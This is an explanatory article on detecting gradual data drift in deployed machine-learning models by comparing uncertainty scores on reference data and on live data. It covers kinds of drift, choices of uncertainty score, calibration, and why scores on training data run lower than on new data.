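# Comparing a model's uncertainty on training data and on live data to detect slow drift

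## The model, its data and the problem of slow change

Uncertainty-based drift detection is a method for monitoring a machine-learning model after deployment. Many models output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, and the method compares this measure on data from the time of training with the same measure on live data. If uncertainty has risen overall, the inputs have probably drifted from the training data, and the model's errors may be increasing too. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks datasets, describes the method's purpose as finding drift that is likely to degrade performance.

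Such a method is needed because engineers can check every prediction against the correct answer during development, but mostly cannot once the model is in use. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often missing at runtime, so operators watch for changes in the data as a proxy for lost accuracy. Even such indirect monitoring is rare in medicine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians who do check tend to do so by hand and sporadically, and patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in accuracy.

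Even where correct answers do arrive, an alarm based on prediction error can come late, especially when the change is gradual. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review about computer models that track a physical system, points out that prediction error may rise only after the data have changed.

### Training data, reference data and live data

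Engineers fit a model to a training set, which consists of example inputs with their correct answers. They usually hold back some data from the same period instead of using it for fitting. This data can serve as a reference set, and the model's uncertainty scores on it define what is normal. The training examples would make a poor standard because a model's uncertainty is usually lower on examples used to fit it than on new ones. Live data are the inputs the model receives after deployment, usually without correct answers. They come in batches, such as a day of scans or a week of loan applications.

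An uncertainty score is a number computed from a model's output or internal state that is higher when the model is less confident in its prediction. Suppose an email filter gives one message a 98% chance of being spam and another a 55% chance. It will label both as spam, but the second gets the higher uncertainty score. The score suits live data because it can be computed without knowing whether either message was spam. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, and a model can be confident in a wrong one.

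### Kinds of drift

Researchers sort changes in data by what has changed. If X is an input and Y is its right answer, P(X) describes how often each input arrives, P(Y) describes how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while the right answer for each input stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The detector should still label a truck in fog as a truck, but it was trained on few pictures like that.

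Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In winter, for example, more patients have flu, but the illness produces the same symptoms as in summer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) matches label shift to problems where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to problems where the input causes the answer.

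In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, so P(Y|X) changes. Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany (2013), in *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence*, describe a reader who loses interest in a newsletter and now counts it as spam. The newsletter hasn't changed, so a filter's confidence about it doesn't change either, and no monitor that uses only the model's output can detect this kind of pure concept drift.

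The three kinds of shift overlap. When flu becomes more common, a patient with a cough is more likely to have it, so label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. Real events often involve all three kinds at once, according to DataEval. Many authors use "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the data over time, and call a change in P(X) "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift. Restricting the term to changes in P(Y|X) is more useful for monitoring, because it separates changes that can show up in unlabelled inputs from those that cannot.

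### Sudden and gradual drift

Drift also differs in pace. When a hospital replaces its scanner over a weekend, every image is different from Monday on, whereas when the population it serves grows older, the images change gradually, with no identifiable date of change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) expresses pace as a width, the distance in the data stream between the point where a drift begins and the point where it is complete, so sudden drift has a width of zero.

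Some authors distinguish gradual drift, in which old and new kinds of data arrive mixed together and the share of the new grows, from incremental drift, in which one kind of data changes continuously. Others use the two terms interchangeably. In the wide sense, gradual drift is a change that happens in small steps over many batches, which covers both.

The continuous form is probably harder to detect. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that its intermediate stages may not be statistically significant, so a test can find no drift at any stage even though the data change substantially overall. Some evaluations also give it less attention. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, for example, calls incremental drift relevant but concentrates on the other forms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*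 (2026) models it as a ramp, with some property of the data moving away from its starting value at constant speed. Under such a ramp, a running average that gives less weight to older data settles at a fixed distance behind the true value.

A slowly evolving risk is a danger of wrong or harmful outputs that grows through gradual drift, with each step inside normal variation. How much of the drift a monitor detects depends heavily on which stretches of data, or windows, the operator compares. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a bell-shaped distribution whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Monitoring software often splits the record in the middle, and the averages of the two halves then differ by only about 5, half the true change. Shorter windows at each end would capture the extremes better, but their averages would be noisier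 because they contain fewer data points. The paper concludes that a detected drift is partly a product of the chosen windows, and that operators can seldom verify it in practice. A fixed reference set removes some of this difficulty because the starting point no longer moves with the data, but the operator must still choose how much recent data to compare with it.

### Judging one input and judging many

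An operator can use uncertainty scores to check whether a single input is unusual or whether the inputs as a group have changed. Researchers call the first task out-of-distribution detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on a sample of one: a detector computes a number from the input and rejects the input as foreign if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes the version based on uncertainty, in which a score above a preset threshold marks a data point as possibly foreign and hints that the data may have shifted.

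Drift detection works on populations of inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) treat it as a two-sample test, which compares a sample from the training period with a sample of live data to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. They note that with a single live example, the problem reduces to anomaly detection. A test result for the population also does not show whether a particular input comes from outside the training distribution.

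Neither kind of monitoring can replace the other. A few bizarre inputs may barely change the average of a large batch, so an operator who tests only batches will miss them. Checking inputs one at a time can miss gradual drift, which may move every input so little that almost all of them still look ordinary.

### A running example

Suppose a classifier receives 100 inputs a week. On the reference set, its uncertainty scores are roughly normal (bell-shaped), with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two thirds of inputs score between 0.30 and 0.50. The mean of a week's scores varies far less than a single score, because high and low scores partly cancel. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly mean is 0.10 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.01. The weekly mean will then lie between 0.39 and 0.41 in about two weeks out of three.

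Now a drift begins that raises the mean score by 0.001 a week without changing the spread. Each weekly increase is a tenth of the normal variation in the weekly mean, so comparing one week with the next has almost no chance of detecting the drift. The operator also has an alarm that flags any single input scoring above about 0.63, the threshold for the top 1% of reference scores. Before the drift, it flags about one input a week.

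| Weeks since the drift began | Mean score | Expected flags a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 2.1 |

After 30 weeks the expected number of flags has doubled from one a week to two, but anyone watching would be very unlikely to notice. Even without drift, chance produces two or more flags in about one week out of four, and at the week-30 rate more than a third of weeks would still have one flag or none. The mean score has risen by 0.03, three times its normal weekly variation, but the alarm discards most of this evidence by reducing each score to a yes or a no. An operator could add up the flags and find about 46 over the 30 weeks instead of the expected 30, but that would mean monitoring the population rather than individual scores.

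Detecting drift this way requires uncertainty scores from both the training data and the live data. A live mean of 0.43 is a marked rise for this classifier, but it might be unusually low for one with a harder task, since the level of the score depends on the model, the task and how engineers compute uncertainty. An operator therefore needs a baseline to interpret it. The reference mean of 0.40 isn't enough by itself either, because it describes the training period and would stay the same however much the live data changed. Dolin and colleagues' proposal for clinical monitoring also requires both sets of data, because it tests the hypothesis that data from before and after deployment follow the same distribution.

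### Where the idea came from

The idea of monitoring a classifier's confidence for signs of change goes back at least to the 1990s. Lindstrom and colleagues credit Lewis, who in 1995 proposed estimating a text classifier's accuracy from its own outputs so that an expert could step in when the estimate was low. In 1999, Lanquillon counted the confident predictions in each batch, and in 2010 Žliobaitė used statistical tests to compare predicted class probabilities in a reference window and a current one.

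Lindstrom and colleagues built the comparison into a complete system for sorting documents. Their reference was the first batch of 100 documents that the classifier handled after training. They compared the spread of its confidence on each later batch with the spread on the reference, and retrained the classifier with fresh labels when, for example, two of the last three batches differed from the reference by more than a threshold. Requiring three of the last five lowered the false alarm rate, which is how often a monitor signals drift when nothing has changed. It also lengthened the detection delay, the time between the start of a drift and the alarm.

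On a balanced collection of Reuters news stories, the version that required two batches out of three averaged 83.9% accuracy with 900 labelled documents. A detector based on errors reached 83.7% but needed labels for all 6,200, and accuracy without any updating was 78.0%. But on an unbalanced set of newsgroup posts, the same version did slightly worse than no updating, 71.7% against 73.5%, because the threshold was too high.

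The researchers created most of these drifts by switching the topic of interest at a known point, so the results bear mainly on sudden change. There was a hint of slow drift in one stream of news articles, where the signal began to climb well before the switch. When the researchers shuffled the articles within each topic period, this early climb largely disappeared, which they took as a sign that the news had been drifting on its own.

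Sethi and Kantardzic (2015), in *Don't Pay for Validation*, used a simpler quantity called margin density, which is the share of inputs that fall close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain. They developed the method further in 2017. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) returned to comparing whole distributions. Its detector sorts older and newer uncertainty values into histograms and compares them with a chi-square test.

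## Choosing an uncertainty score

Before comparing a model's uncertainty in the training period and in live use, an operator has to choose how to compute it. The scores that need the least computation use only the probabilities that a classifier already outputs. Others need several predictions for each input, or access to the network's internal state. A good score for monitoring responds to the drift the operator cares about and stays steady when nothing has changed.

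### Scores from a single prediction

Most neural classifiers end with softmax, which converts the network's raw outputs into one probability for each class, adding up to 1. For example, a three-class classifier might output (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for a sharp photograph and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for a blurred one (both sets of probabilities are DataEval's examples).

The simplest score is 1 minus the highest class probability, which gives 0.05 for the sharp photograph and 0.60 for the blurred one. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* uses almost the same formula, but it subtracts the probability of the correct class from 1, so an operator cannot compute it for unlabeled live data.

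The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.92 and 0.05. A small margin means high uncertainty, so engineers either subtract the margin from 1 or flag every input whose margin is below a chosen threshold. Seldon's *Model Uncertainty*, the documentation for a drift detection library, describes the flag as an option. The library then compares the share of flagged inputs in the reference set and the live data, much as Sethi and Kantardzic did with margin density.

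Entropy uses all the probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the sharp photograph, the three terms are 0.049, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to about 0.23. For the blurred one, they are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, which add up to about 1.08. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. With three classes, entropy can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, so the blurred photograph's entropy is close to the maximum. DataEval and Seldon use entropy by default, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a change in entropy as one of its drift signals.

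With only two classes, all three scores put inputs in the same order. With more classes they can disagree, as two further predictions show:

| Class probabilities | 1 − highest | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The third prediction is the most uncertain of the four by margin, but two others are more uncertain by entropy. The margin is therefore useful for detecting drift that makes two similar classes harder to tell apart, while entropy also rises when probability spreads across many classes.

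The choice of score can greatly affect how often drift is detected. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that pick an answer from a list of options. It used streams of 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 from a changed source, and monitored each score with a running sum. When the subject matter changed completely, monitoring the highest probability detected the change in 98% of streams for a small model and 97% for a larger one. Monitoring entropy detected it in only 33% and 6%.

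Normalisation probably explains much of this gap. The researchers used normalised entropy, which usually means entropy divided by its maximum for the number of options. Two of their three new tasks had 20 and 77 options. If a model splits its probability evenly among four options, its normalised entropy is 1 when those are the only options but about 0.32 when there are 77, although the highest probability is 0.25 in both cases. An operator whose list of classes changes over time should check for this effect before relying on entropy.

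### Scores from repeated predictions

A softmax classifier cannot answer "none of the above", because its probabilities must add up to 1. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a zip code reader that receives a picture of a squashed bug and must still divide its probability among the ten digits. Repeating a prediction under slightly different conditions can reveal uncertainty that a single output does not show.

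Monte Carlo dropout does this with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network S times, which gives S sets of probabilities. They can then compute the entropy of the average, or the variance of the predicted class's probability:

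Variance = Σ (pₛ − p̄)² / (S − 1)

Here pₛ is that class's probability on pass s and p̄ is its average over all passes. The method adds no computation to training if the network already uses dropout, but each prediction needs S passes.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a Monte Carlo dropout score depends on the dropout rate. The passes are also all variations on one trained network, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. It can still detect inputs that are very different from the training data. In *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits and turned the variance over 100 passes into a score. The median score was 0.33 on new digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothes.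 In a second experiment, with passenger data from the Titanic, two other scores fell almost to zero on unrelated data, so a monitor should test for decreases as well as increases.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Its members tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree on others. An ensemble of M members needs M times as much storage, and M times as much computation for training and prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five members is common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) reports total run times in its drift experiments of 6,821 seconds for a plain network, 7,339 for dropout with 100 passes, and 15,653 for an ensemble of three.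 The gap between dropout and the ensemble was probably this large because the networks were small and the experiments included repeated retraining. The choice of method made little difference to the quality of drift detection.

Disagreement among ensemble members is an indirect sign of unfamiliar data. It involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, and members that have learned nearly the same function will agree even when they are all wrong (*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, 2026). In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the members of an ensemble trained on digits disagreed about letters that looked unlike any digit, but agreed about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

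How engineers measure disagreement also matters. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that a score recording only whether the members choose the same top class is exactly zero for most inputs, familiar or not. They also measured how often a score ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one, where 50% is chance. For a deep ensemble tested on pictures of textures, the top-class score reached 76.2% and an entropy-based score reached 82.5%. For an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share most of their layers, the figures were 53.7% and 81.5%.

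### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the predicted probabilities and measures how far an input lies from known data. As a network processes an input, it produces lists of numbers that represent it internally. Engineers take one such list, z, and measure its distance to the kth nearest example in a stored collection. Alternatively, they can summarise the stored examples by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ and compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction:

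d(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Either version needs only one pass through the network, but it also needs the stored data and access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers often don't offer. Gillis and Trappenberg add that these methods work best when training has preserved the distances between inputs, so that unusual inputs stay apart from ordinary ones in the internal representation.

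In Saeed and colleagues' streams, nearest-neighbour distance revealed a change of subject in 97% to 98% of cases. But a model that used only distance to predict errors scored just 54% and 50%, where 50% is chance. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and some familiar-looking questions got confident wrong answers. Distance is therefore more useful alongside a score based on predictions than in place of one.

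### Noise in the task and gaps in the training data

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the task. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to show whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, training on more photographs won't resolve the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data of the right kind can reduce it.

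Entropy alone cannot separate the two, but an ensemble can. Engineers compute the entropy of the members' average prediction, which is the total uncertainty, and subtract the average of the members' own entropies, which is the aleatoric part. The remainder is called mutual information and serves as the epistemic part:

Mutual information = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the amount by which knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

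If every member of the ensemble gives a blurred photograph the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), total entropy and each member's entropy are both 0.69 nats, so mutual information is zero. Now suppose that for a photograph of an unfamiliar breed, half the members output (0.95, 0.05) and half output (0.05, 0.95). The average is again (0.5, 0.5) and total entropy is still 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.20. Mutual information is therefore 0.49, and most of the uncertainty is epistemic.

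Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found several inconsistencies in the separation. According to the summary in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), one is that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If the members' probabilities for a class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, mutual information is about 0.19 nats, but if half the members are certain of one class and half of the other, it is 0.69. The 2026 paper also describes a variance-based alternative. For the unfamiliar breed, the variance of the members' probabilities is 0.20 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05, so this method also attributes most of the uncertainty to a lack of data.

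In principle, each kind of drift should affect the two parts differently:

- Covariate shift towards inputs unlike the training data should raise epistemic uncertainty. If live inputs instead move towards cases that the training data covered well but that are hard to tell apart, only aleatoric uncertainty should rise.
- Label shift changes the mix of easy and hard classes, so average uncertainty can rise, fall or stay the same. When Saeed and colleagues changed only the balance of classes, neither the highest probability nor entropy revealed the change in any stream.
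- Pure concept drift changes neither part for a model that engineers leave as it is.

In practice, uncertainty scores follow this pattern only some of the time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), a model was applied to patients from a different study than the one it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high for the new patients, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed within about 10% of its earlier level. But in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), both rose under a shift that should have raised only epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes more generally that a shift creates epistemic uncertainty by definition, but whether a given score reflects it depends on the method.

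Gradual change may be especially hard to detect with epistemic uncertainty if the model keeps learning. Hofman and colleagues simulated loan applications and replaced older, high-earning applicants with younger, low-earning ones. A sudden replacement produced a small, brief spike in epistemic uncertainty. When the replacement took place over 1,000 applications, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Their model learned the right answer after every prediction and could adapt during the change, so the result may not hold for a fixed model.

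Total entropy is a reasonable default because drift can raise either part of it. An operator who already has an ensemble can also track mutual information for a hint about the cause. A rise in mutual information suggests new kinds of input, while a rise in only the rest of the entropy suggests noisier or harder inputs.

### Calibration and stability

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that examines retina scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease should show disease. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs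 by a constant fitted on held-out data. This changes the probabilities but not the predicted class.

A drift monitor can work without calibrated scores because it compares a score with earlier values of the same score. For the classifier whose reference scores have a mean of 0.40 and whose weekly mean normally varies by 0.01, a badly calibrated version that doubled every score would have a reference mean of 0.80 and a weekly variation of 0.02. A drift that would have raised the mean by 0.03 would then raise it by 0.06, which is still three times the weekly variation. More complicated distortions can make a monitor more or less sensitive, but a distortion that stays the same over time does not by itself make the scores appear to drift.

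A change in how engineers compute the score can look like drift. If the score is entropy and a software update switches from natural logarithms to base 2, a mean of 0.40 becomes about 0.58, although the data haven't changed. In a system where the mean normally varies by about 0.01 a week, that jump is almost 18 times the normal variation. Changing the temperature, the dropout rate, the number of passes or the model itself can have a similar effect. Engineers should keep these settings constant, record them, and recompute the reference scores whenever they change one.

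The evidence also suggests that better calibration does little to improve drift detection. In Winter and colleagues' tests, the best-calibrated method had no clear advantage, although they had expected better-calibrated scores to detect drift better. Calibration may fail once drift begins. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning and temperature scaling cut a small model's average calibration error on shifted data from 0.289 to 0.087, but the error on new subjects was still several times that on familiar data.

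Calibration matters more when an operator wants to estimate accuracy from confidence. Checking calibration requires at least occasional true labels, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* therefore tracks the change in calibration error as a separate signal once delayed labels arrive.

### Regression and object detection

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, and often outputs a single number with no probabilities. DataEval's method does not cover such models, but Seldon's library does, by measuring how much the predictions vary across dropout passes or ensemble members.

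If each ensemble member outputs both a prediction μₘ and an estimate of the noise σₘ², engineers can again separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

Total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

Suppose three ensemble members predict 10, 12 and 14 degrees, each with a noise variance of 4. The aleatoric part is 4, the epistemic part is the variance of the predictions, about 2.7, and the total is about 6.7. If the members output only a prediction, only the epistemic part can be computed.

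These scores depend on the unit and often on the size of the quantity being predicted. A model of house prices may be off by about 5% for both cheap and expensive houses. If expensive houses become more common on the market, its variance will rise even though its relative accuracy hasn't changed. Dividing the standard deviation by the predicted price would avoid this.

An object detector finds any number of objects in an image and gives each one a box and class probabilities, so it produces one uncertainty score per detection. Detections in the same image tend to share the same light and weather, so they carry less information than the same number of detections from different images. Averaging the scores within each image and treating each image as one observation is safer.

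The confidence threshold can also hide drift, because detectors usually discard boxes that score below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a detector finds three trucks with confidences of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.52, an average of 0.66. If fog then lowers each score by 0.10, the detector discards two of the trucks, and the average rises to 0.80 because only the first truck is counted. An operator can guard against this by recording scores before applying the threshold and by tracking the number of detections per image.

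### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. An operator with access to these probabilities can calculate their entropy and average it over an answer, which gives an uncertainty score with little extra computation. But this score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Rudner and Toner note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to the same question, yet each requires different predictions about the next word.

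Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The operator samples several answers to the same question, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. If eight of ten answers name Paris and two name Lyon, the score is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 nats. If all ten name Paris, the score is zero, even if their wording differs.

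The drawback is the time sampling takes, which Hofman and colleagues measured for a small open model on a single graphics card. Generating 20 answers took about 66 seconds one at a time and 10 seconds in a batch, while grouping them took at most 1.7 seconds. An operator with heavy traffic could score a random sample of requests, since drift detection needs only a representative set.

When a language model chooses from a fixed list of options, as in Saeed and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary classifier scores apply and no sampling is needed.

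Little work from 2025 and 2026 tracks any of these scores over time. Saeed and colleagues come closest, but their streams contain only 400 inputs and the change is sudden. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed GPT-4o-mini through 30 conversations of 100 turns each, during which its accuracy declined. The consistency of its replies rose between turns 6 and 15, and fell from 0.79 to 0.64 only long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. A monitor that treated inconsistency as uncertainty would have shown uncertainty falling as the model was failing. This decline happened within conversations, so it doesn't show how such a score would behave as a population of users slowly changes.

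Uncertainty scores may also miss outdated knowledge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signals for outdated facts were separate from those for uncertainty in six models. Removing ten directions associated with uncertainty reduced the detection of outdated facts by less than one percentage point.

### What speaks for each score

For a classifier, entropy or the highest class probability is a sensible starting point. The scores that need more computation make most sense where an operator needs to know why uncertainty has changed.

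| Score | Extra cost | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Almost none | Simple; did well in tests with many answer options |
| Margin | Almost none | Responds to confusion between two similar classes |
| Entropy | Almost none | Uses all the probabilities; the default in common software |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many passes per input | Needs only one trained network; also works for regression |
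| Ensemble disagreement | Several times the training and prediction cost | Helps separate unfamiliar inputs from noisy ones |
| Distance from training data | Stored examples and access to the internal state | Detects unfamiliar inputs even if the predictions look confident |
| Token entropy | Almost none if token probabilities are available | Cheap enough to compute for every answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers per question | Ignores differences in wording |

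## What scores on training data and on live data each show

An in-sample score is a model's uncertainty about an example it was trained on. An out-of-sample score is its uncertainty about any other example. Live inputs get out-of-sample scores, so comparing them with in-sample scores mixes the effect of drift with the effect of training. Training can produce a large difference even if the data haven't changed.

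### Why in-sample scores are too low

Most classifiers learn from hard labels, which give the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The usual training loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. At p = 0.60 the loss is 0.51, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.05. The model already picks the right class at 0.60, but training keeps raising p because the loss reaches zero only at p = 1. The model's confidence on new examples rises only as far as they resemble the training examples, because training does not act on them directly.

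The best evidence comes from membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training set. Many of these attacks look for unusually high confidence, so they work only if scores differ between training records and other records. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, studied a network trained on 20,000 shopping records from Purchase100, a benchmark with 100 classes of customer. Its average confidence differed by more than 25% between training and test records, and its mean entropy was 0.389 on training records and 0.576 on test records.

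They then trained a network with softer labels, which gave the right class a much lower probability, and with a penalty for confident predictions. Mean entropy was 4.485 on training records and 4.490 on test records, so the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that hard labels cause much of it. But the maximum entropy for 100 classes is ln 100, or about 4.61, so this network's entropy could rise only slightly if the data drifted.

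More recent figures show how much the gap depends on overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. In *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) trained the same type of network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, they used a tenth of the images and left out the usual randomly cropped and flipped copies to produce severe overfitting.

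| | Normal training | Severe overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy on training images | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy on test images | 91.7% | 54.9% |
| Gap in mean confidence | 0.017 | 0.216 |
| The same gap in standard deviations | 0.15 | 1.47 |
| Chance that a random training image gets higher confidence than a random test image | 54% | 94% |

The gap under normal training is almost useless for telling whether a single image was in the training set, but it could still cause frequent false alarms in a drift monitor. For example, a monitor might average the scores of 100 independent inputs each week and signal drift when the average is more than three standard errors above the baseline. With a correct baseline, chance alone would trigger it about once in 740 weeks. If the baseline is too low by 0.15 standard deviations of a single score, it is too low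 by 1.5 standard errors of the weekly mean, and false alarms come about once in 15 weeks. Larger batches make false alarms more frequent because the standard error shrinks while the gap stays the same.

In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained 254 networks, each on a random half of a dataset, so about half of the networks had trained on any given image. They could then compare confidence in the right label for the same image between networks that had trained on it and networks that hadn't, which ruled out differences in difficulty between training and test examples as an explanation. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and their confidence in those examples varies less from model to model. But confidence also depends on difficulty. An easy new image can get high confidence and a hard training image fairly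 low confidence, so an operator can't correct in-sample scores by adding the same amount to each.

The extra confidence may also extend only to inputs very close to each training example. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, added increasing noise to artificial data and found that a classifier's confidence changed more for training examples than for new ones. They attribute this to local peaks of confidence around the training points. If so, a live input that closely resembles a training example may still get a noticeably higher uncertainty score than the example itself.

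### Agreement among ensemble members

In an ensemble, the gap can be wider because the members tend to agree more on examples they have all learned from. In *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021) counted how many of ten networks classified each CIFAR-10 image correctly. The number was higher for training images, and the difference grew as the networks overfitted. Among images that the same number of networks got right, average confidence was nearly the same for training and test images, so agreement accounted for most of the gap in confidence.

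For example, suppose an ensemble has ten members, and each gives a probability of 0.90 to either "dog" or "wolf" and 0.10 to the other. On a training picture of a dog, all ten give 0.90 to "dog". The average prediction is (0.90, 0.10), entropy is 0.33 nats and mutual information is zero. On a new picture, eight give 0.90 to "dog" and two give 0.90 to "wolf". The average is now (0.74, 0.26), entropy is 0.57 nats and mutual information is 0.25 nats. The ensemble is less confident than before, even though each member is just as confident.

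*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an exact result for a linear model that has more weights than training examples. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and trains until it fits the data perfectly. The variance of the members' predictions for an input x is then

Variance = α²‖Px‖²

Here P keeps only the part of x that no weighted sum of the training inputs can reproduce. A training input has no such part, so its variance is zero. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0). Training can change the first weight but not the second, which keeps its random starting value in every member. All members therefore agree on (1, 0), but for a new input (0.8, 0.6) the variance is 0.6²α² = 0.36α². Practical networks are not linear and rarely fit their training data this perfectly, but the example shows how disagreement can vanish on training data while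 the model remains uncertain elsewhere.

Distance scores have a simpler version of the same problem. If the stored collection includes the example being scored, that example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

### Checking for the gap

Comparing a model's accuracy on training and held-out data quickly indicates how misleading its in-sample scores may be. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that late in training, calibration error fell to zero on the training set but approached the error rate on the test set. A network that is always right and fully confident on its training data is perfectly calibrated there. If it is just as confident on new data but right only 80% of the time, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. In most of the settings studied, the gap between training and test calibration error was no larger than the gap between training and test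 error rates.

This check is rough. On Purchase100, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher on training data than on test data. The overfitted CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy gap more than twice as large, but a smaller gap in confidence.

Kamulete's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the documentation for a statistics package, warns that comparing in-sample with out-of-sample scores invalidates a drift test. Seldon also advises users to keep training examples out of the reference set.

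Scores on training data can sometimes work as the reference. Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, built a system that recognises what a person is doing from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. They used scores on training samples to set a threshold meant to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, and it rejected 5.2% of held-out ones. But the held-out samples came from the same 80-second recordings as the training samples, so the two sets were unusually similar. A small gap between scores on training data and on new data also matters less when checking single inputs than when testing the mean of a large batch.

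### How else training data and live data differ

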